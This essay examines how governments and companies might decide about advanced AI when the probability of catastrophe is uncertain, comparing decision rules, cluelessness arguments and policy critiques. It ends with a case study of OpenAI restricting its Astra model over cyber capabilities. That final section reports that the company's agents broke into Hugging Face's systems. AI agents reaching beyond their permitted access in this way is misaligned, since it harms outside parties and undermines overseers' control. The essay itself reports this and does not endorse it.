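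As stated, the argument supports paying attention to AI more than it supports expecting a disaster. In a shorter version, AI Impacts connects it to danger by adding that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. AI Impacts also gives the objection that electricity production has enormous effects on the world, yet nobody regards power companies as an existential threat. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* argues more specifically, though still without describing how anyone would die, that AI could replace human labour in some of the most valuable fields, which could transform society very quickly and raise many serious problems at once.

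AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a test of how such arguments affect the American public. The researchers polled about 570 people in four rounds, with 500 in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the chance again. In the main round, 65% of people didn't change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

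The argument from large impacts was among the least effective at raising estimates. The second species argument raised them more, but the most effective arguments were about people misusing AI, AI helping people make other dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for humans to control. So people responded more to familiar human failings than to a new kind of agent, and least to arguments that gave very little detail.

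AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy, and says it involved no careful analysis or checking for errors. If the 500 people were divided evenly, only about 45 of them read each argument. At the average rates, about nine would have raised their estimate and seven lowered it, so two or three people could change an argument's place in the ranking. People also gave substantially lower estimates when they entered their answers by choosing from buttons, perhaps because buttons marked "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

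One of the eleven arguments was a fake. It was introduced as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the danger.

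## How to choose when the probabilities are unknown

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI before anyone settles how likely a catastrophe is. The usual method is to compare expected values. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies the value of every possible result by its probability and adds up the products.

Take a much simplified choice. Going ahead with a rival intelligence is worth +10 points if it works out and −1,000 if it ends in catastrophe, which has probability p. Waiting is worth +2 for certain. The expected value of going ahead is

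10(1 − p) − 1,000p = 10 − 1,010p,

which is more than 2 only if p is below 8/1,010, or about 0.8%. The points are invented, and the threshold depends on them. Someone who counted a catastrophe as −100,000 would go ahead only if p were below about 0.008%.

With the original points, the median sceptic in the eight-week project, at 0.12%, should go ahead, and the median worried participant, at 20%, should wait. But suppose a minister has an imprecise credence that runs from 0.1% to 10%. Her expected value for going ahead then runs from +9 to −91, so she can't decide by comparing expected values.

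### Rules for a range of probabilities

The minister could use a single best guess. The middle of her range is 5.05%, which makes going ahead worth −41, so she should wait. If she takes the geometric mean of the odds instead, she gets about 1%, and waiting is still slightly better. But if she had put the bottom of her range at 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the same method would give 0.74%, and she should go ahead. Her decision would then depend on a distinction too fine for anyone to defend.

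A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, so between one and four of its six sides have stars. Lohn calls the lowest possible chance of rolling a star, 1/6, its "Belief" and the highest, 4/6, its "Plausibility". A person who had to give one probability might reasonably say 1/3, because a third of the visible sides have stars. In the same way, an expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% might have strong evidence on both sides or almost none. Either expert would make the same choice today, but the one with little evidence has far more to gain from further research.

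Another rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Going ahead could end at −1,000 and waiting can't, so the minister should wait. She would have to wait even if p were one in a trillion. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who took this rule seriously could never cross a street. A milder version compares the worst *expected values* in her range, which are −91 for going ahead and +2 for waiting. This weights remote dangers by their probability, but the result depends entirely on the top of the range. If someone convinces her that she can't rule out a p of 1%, she has to wait, regardless of the other evidence.

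A third approach is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one. If the minister goes ahead and p is 10%, she gets −91 when she could have had +2, a regret of 93. If she waits and p is 0.1%, her regret is about 7, so she should wait. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, apply this rule to a doctor who must either operate or keep a patient under observation, and who knows only a range for the probability of illness. They assume surgery always removes the disease, so the rule amounts to comparing the middle of the range with the threshold. The minister's choice has the same form, so she would go ahead only if the top of her range were below about 1.5%. One objection is that adding a third option, even one she would never choose, can change which of the first two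 has the smaller maximum regret.

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. Under the version adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle is easy to accept when the measures are cheap, but almost anything might conceivably be harmful, so someone has to set a threshold for how probable the damage must be before the principle applies. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), which is about whether AI systems might suffer, objects that under deep uncertainty nobody can tell which side of such a threshold a case falls on. The minister has the same problem if precautions start at 1%, because her range extends both below and above that figure.

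She could also insist on a robust choice, one that is better at every probability in her range. Neither option passes, because going ahead is better below 0.8% and waiting is better above it. Many philosophers would then say that she may do either. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga showed that this rule can let her pass up a certain profit. Suppose she is offered two bets, one after the other, on a claim whose probability she can only place within a very wide range. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but the rule lets her refuse each in turn and make nothing.

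Most of these rules favor waiting because the possible loss (−1,000) is much larger than the possible gain (+10). This result also depends on waiting being perfectly safe.

### If waiting is dangerous too

Cowen rejects that assumption. He imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He also argues that AI could help with other existential risks and that a pause might let China take the lead, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement.

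To include this in the example, give waiting its own probability q of the same catastrophe. Its expected value is then 2(1 − q) − 1,000q = 2 − 1,002q, and going ahead is better only if

p < (8 + 1,002q)/1,010 ≈ 0.008 + 0.99q.

| Risk of waiting (q) | Go ahead if p is below | If p is actually | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.3% | 2% | Wait |
| 5% | 5.8% | 5.5% | Go ahead |
| 19.5% | 20.1% | 20% | Go ahead |

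In the last row, going ahead has a one in five chance of catastrophe but is still the better choice, because waiting is almost as dangerous. The choice depends on the difference between the two risks. The simple worst-case rule no longer helps, since both options could end at −1,000.

Cowen's argument is a good reason to think that q is above zero. To justify going ahead, he also has to show that waiting would reduce the risk by less than about 0.8 percentage points. That is a claim about the long-run effects of AI, which he says nobody can foresee. People who want a pause have to show that it would reduce the risk by more than that, not just that p is frighteningly high.

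It can be easier to judge the difference between two risks than to judge either one alone. A sailor who doesn't know how bad a storm will be still knows that a life jacket makes him less likely to drown. If the minister were confident that waiting would cut the risk by two percentage points, she should wait, whether q was 0.1% or 10%.

How much waiting reduces the risk depends on what people do in the meantime. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the danger of running existing AI models, which builds up month by month, from the danger of moving to more capable ones, which depends on how far developers go and not on how fast. A pause postpones the danger from more capable models, but the danger from existing ones keeps building. If existing models carry a 0.1% risk a month and the next advance carries a 5% risk, a year's pause adds about 1.2 percentage points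 of risk. The pause is worthwhile if safety research during that year halves the risk of the advance, a reduction of 2.5 points, but it raises the total risk if the research cuts the risk of the advance by only a tenth, or 0.5 points.

In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. It falls to 8% if a company first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then resumes development, provided the research can bring monthly risk within a set limit after a delay of no more than a year. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so the model is better evidence of how a pause could work than of how much it would reduce the risk.

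### Effects nobody can foresee

Both p and q leave out most of what would follow from either choice. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we can't foresee most of the consequences of anything we do. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman whose descendants include Adolf Hitler. Lenman concluded that if the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, we are almost entirely clueless about what is right.

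Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the later effects of an act neither fade away nor cancel out. Someone who stops to help an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds. This can change which children they conceive, and therefore everything those children go on to do. We also shouldn't expect the good and bad effects to balance. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the total will typically be around √10,000 = 100 points away from zero, which could easily outweigh the good of helping one person across a road.

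Greaves says this needn't trouble the person deciding whether to help. The unforeseen effects might favour helping by 100 points or walking past by 100 points, and the person has no reason to think either more likely. The *expected* difference is therefore zero, so the benefit to the old woman decides the matter. An Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues similarly that the expected benefit of saving a child is still one life, despite our ignorance of the distant future.

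This reasoning applies the principle of indifference only to two scenarios that mirror each other. Greaves accepts that the principle fails in what she calls complex cases, where there are real reasons on both sides and nobody knows how to weigh them. Suppose a charity prevents deaths from malaria. The survivors may help their country grow richer, or population growth may strain its land and water. These effects have different mechanisms and different evidence, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that even the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make cluelessness a bigger problem than Greaves thinks.

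The choice about AI has effects of both kinds. Going ahead and waiting would each change which engineers are stuck in traffic on a given morning. Nobody can say which set of delays will turn out better, so the minister can ignore them. But going ahead would also create a new kind of mind, which might do harm in ways nobody has imagined or cure diseases nobody expected to cure. Waiting has no equivalent of either possibility, though it could bring other surprises, such as a war or a pandemic that a capable AI might have prevented. The minister can't assume that these effects cancel out just because she can't foresee them.

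She also can't put a probability on a possibility she has never thought of, which philosophers call unawareness. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson have studied how people should change their minds when a new possibility occurs to them. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday. The new idea changes how the old ones compare, making an affair much less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, because a party would explain the secrecy.

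DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, builds a far-reaching argument on unawareness:

1. To prefer one action for the good of everyone, now and in the future, we need grounds for thinking that a better-informed version of ourselves would expect it to have the better total consequences.
2. If our grasp of those consequences is too coarse, we have no such grounds, and we can't call the two actions equally good either.
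3. Our grasp of the total consequences of any action is that coarse.

If all three are true, concern for the good of everyone gives no reason to prefer any action, including work to make AI safe, over any other. DiGiovanni argues that some things would still matter, because people would still have reasons to be honest and compassionate.

Critics reply that even a rough guess about the consequences is probably a little better than chance, and that this is enough to act on. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has evidence of this for guesses about the whole future, and that the considerations people happen to think of may be a biased sample. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues instead that people should use their best judgement even under immense uncertainty.

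The dispute matters most to people who want to count every consequence until the end of time. A minister who cares mainly about people alive today and their children has a smaller problem. She can consider it very bad that everyone might die within a few decades without knowing what would happen in a million years. *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (Cowen, 2006) argues that some short-run benefits are large enough to pursue even if our long-run estimates are extremely uncertain. By the same reasoning, some short-run harms are large enough to avoid despite that uncertainty.

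For surprises that don't cancel out, Dominitz and Manski suggest adding "none of the above" to the list of possibilities, giving it a weight between 0 and 1, and setting limits on how much better or worse each option could be in that case. Suppose the known possibilities favour going ahead by 5 points, and the minister gives the unknown ones a weight of 0.05. If she thinks waiting would be at least 200 points better in those cases, she should wait, because 0.05 × 200 = 10, which is more than 5. If she can say only that waiting would be between 20 and 400 points better, the weighted figure is between 1 and 20, so she still can't decide. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may struggle to choose the weight. But their method does show that a defender of precaution has to argue that surprises are likely to be worse for one option than for the other.

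### Waiting to find out

So far, the minister has treated waiting as a final decision. She could instead wait now and go ahead later, whereas nobody can undo an existential catastrophe. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping an option open has a value of its own if people expect to learn something in the meantime.

Suppose the minister now thinks there is a 95% chance that p is 0.1% and a 5% chance that it is 10%. Her average is about 0.6%, which is below the threshold, and going ahead immediately is worth about 4 points. But suppose a year of research would tell her which figure is right, and the delay would reduce the benefits of success from 10 points to 9. If she learns that p is 0.1%, she goes ahead, which is then worth about 8 points. If she learns that it is 10%, she stays with waiting, which is worth 2. The average is

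0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 2 = 7.7 points.

She should therefore wait for the research, even though going ahead at once is better than never doing so. Waiting would lose its advantage if the year of delay carried more than about a 0.4% risk of the catastrophe. If she learned nothing from the research, she would lose a point by waiting.

Whether waiting or acting keeps the future open depends on the subject. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) discusses the same trade-off for climate policy. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a point of no return. In that case, delay is the irreversible choice, because the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime stays in the air for centuries. With AI, building the system is usually harder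 to reverse than waiting. Someone who shares Cowen's worries could reply that losing the lead to a hostile country would also be hard to reverse.

A pause also limits people to what they can learn without building anything new. They can study existing models, but those may not behave like more capable ones. This favours the small, correctable steps that Popper recommended, unless the next step is irreversible.

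### Rough numbers and public policy

Everything the minister has done so far depends on figures that someone had to make up, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan don't want governments to rely on such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases or a reliable theory, and that neither exists for extinction by AI. That leaves personal judgement, which nobody can check for events this rare. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives a figure below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that she did worse than someone without this habit. In the worked example, the habit would be enough to stop the minister from ever going ahead.

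They also object that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If officials multiply even a 1% risk by billions of lives, they can justify almost any restriction, much as Pascal's wager uses the prospect of infinite happiness to justify belief in God, however small the chance that he exists.

Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that governments choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. In a later essay, "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they call for resilience, the ability of society to withstand and recover from harm. More secure software, for instance, protects hospitals against ordinary criminals as well as AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends that governments build technical expertise and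 the ability to test and monitor AI systems, because waiting for experts to agree isn't viable. But it warns that many preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right.

Suppose resilience measures pay for themselves and halve the probability of catastrophe. Going ahead with them is then worth

10(1 − p/2) − 1,000(p/2) = 10 − 505p.

Going ahead with the resilience measures is better than going ahead without them at any value of p above zero, so the minister should adopt them without needing to know p. This is the main advantage of Kapoor and Narayanan's proposal. But if waiting is safe, it is still better than going ahead with the measures when p is above about 1.6%. The measures double the risk she can accept, but she still doesn't know whether the actual risk is below that level. They also help less against extinction than against smaller disasters, because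 they can make extinction less likely but can't help anyone recover from it.

Kapoor and Narayanan say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader replied in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should do good whether the risk is high or low. Kapoor and Narayanan put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a respectable political principle, but democracies don't apply it everywhere. A drug company, for example, has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it.

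*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using probabilities because they let people see who has been consistently right about AI progress. People can also use probabilities alongside scenarios and other tools. The two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to, since Kapoor and Narayanan also support forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects.

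Writing down rough numbers, even guesses, can also show that a decision depends on an assumption nobody has argued for. A government that lets companies go ahead has made a choice, even if no official has estimated a probability. In the worked example, that choice makes sense only if going ahead adds less than about 0.8 percentage points to the risk. Stating the figure lets other people dispute it.

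### OpenAI's decision about Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a new model it had not yet released, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

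OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its safety framework required. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

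OpenAI used the delay to learn more about Astra. The model got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of them in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In another test, it found a way to take control of a computer when the user's browser opened a file. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model was Critical. The company said its safeguards were now good enough for release, but it would at first limit access to the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers.

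"Cannot rule out" is a test of what Lohn calls Plausibility. It let OpenAI restrict Astra without strong evidence that it was dangerous, as long as the company lacked good evidence that it wasn't. The rule suited the case because a few weeks' delay was a small harm compared with a major cyberattack, and the company could lift the restrictions later. Tests could also settle most of the question within those weeks. A rule like this would be much harder to apply to what a rival intelligence might want, since nobody has a test that could rule out a dangerous answer.

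OpenAI also wrote the rule, ran most of the tests and decided when the safeguards were sufficient, while having a strong commercial reason to release the model. Some of the delay came instead from a two-week pause in certain training, which the company began after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote its framework to track particular abilities, including biological, chemical and cyber ones and AI's ability to improve itself, so a model that was dangerous in some other way could pass every test.
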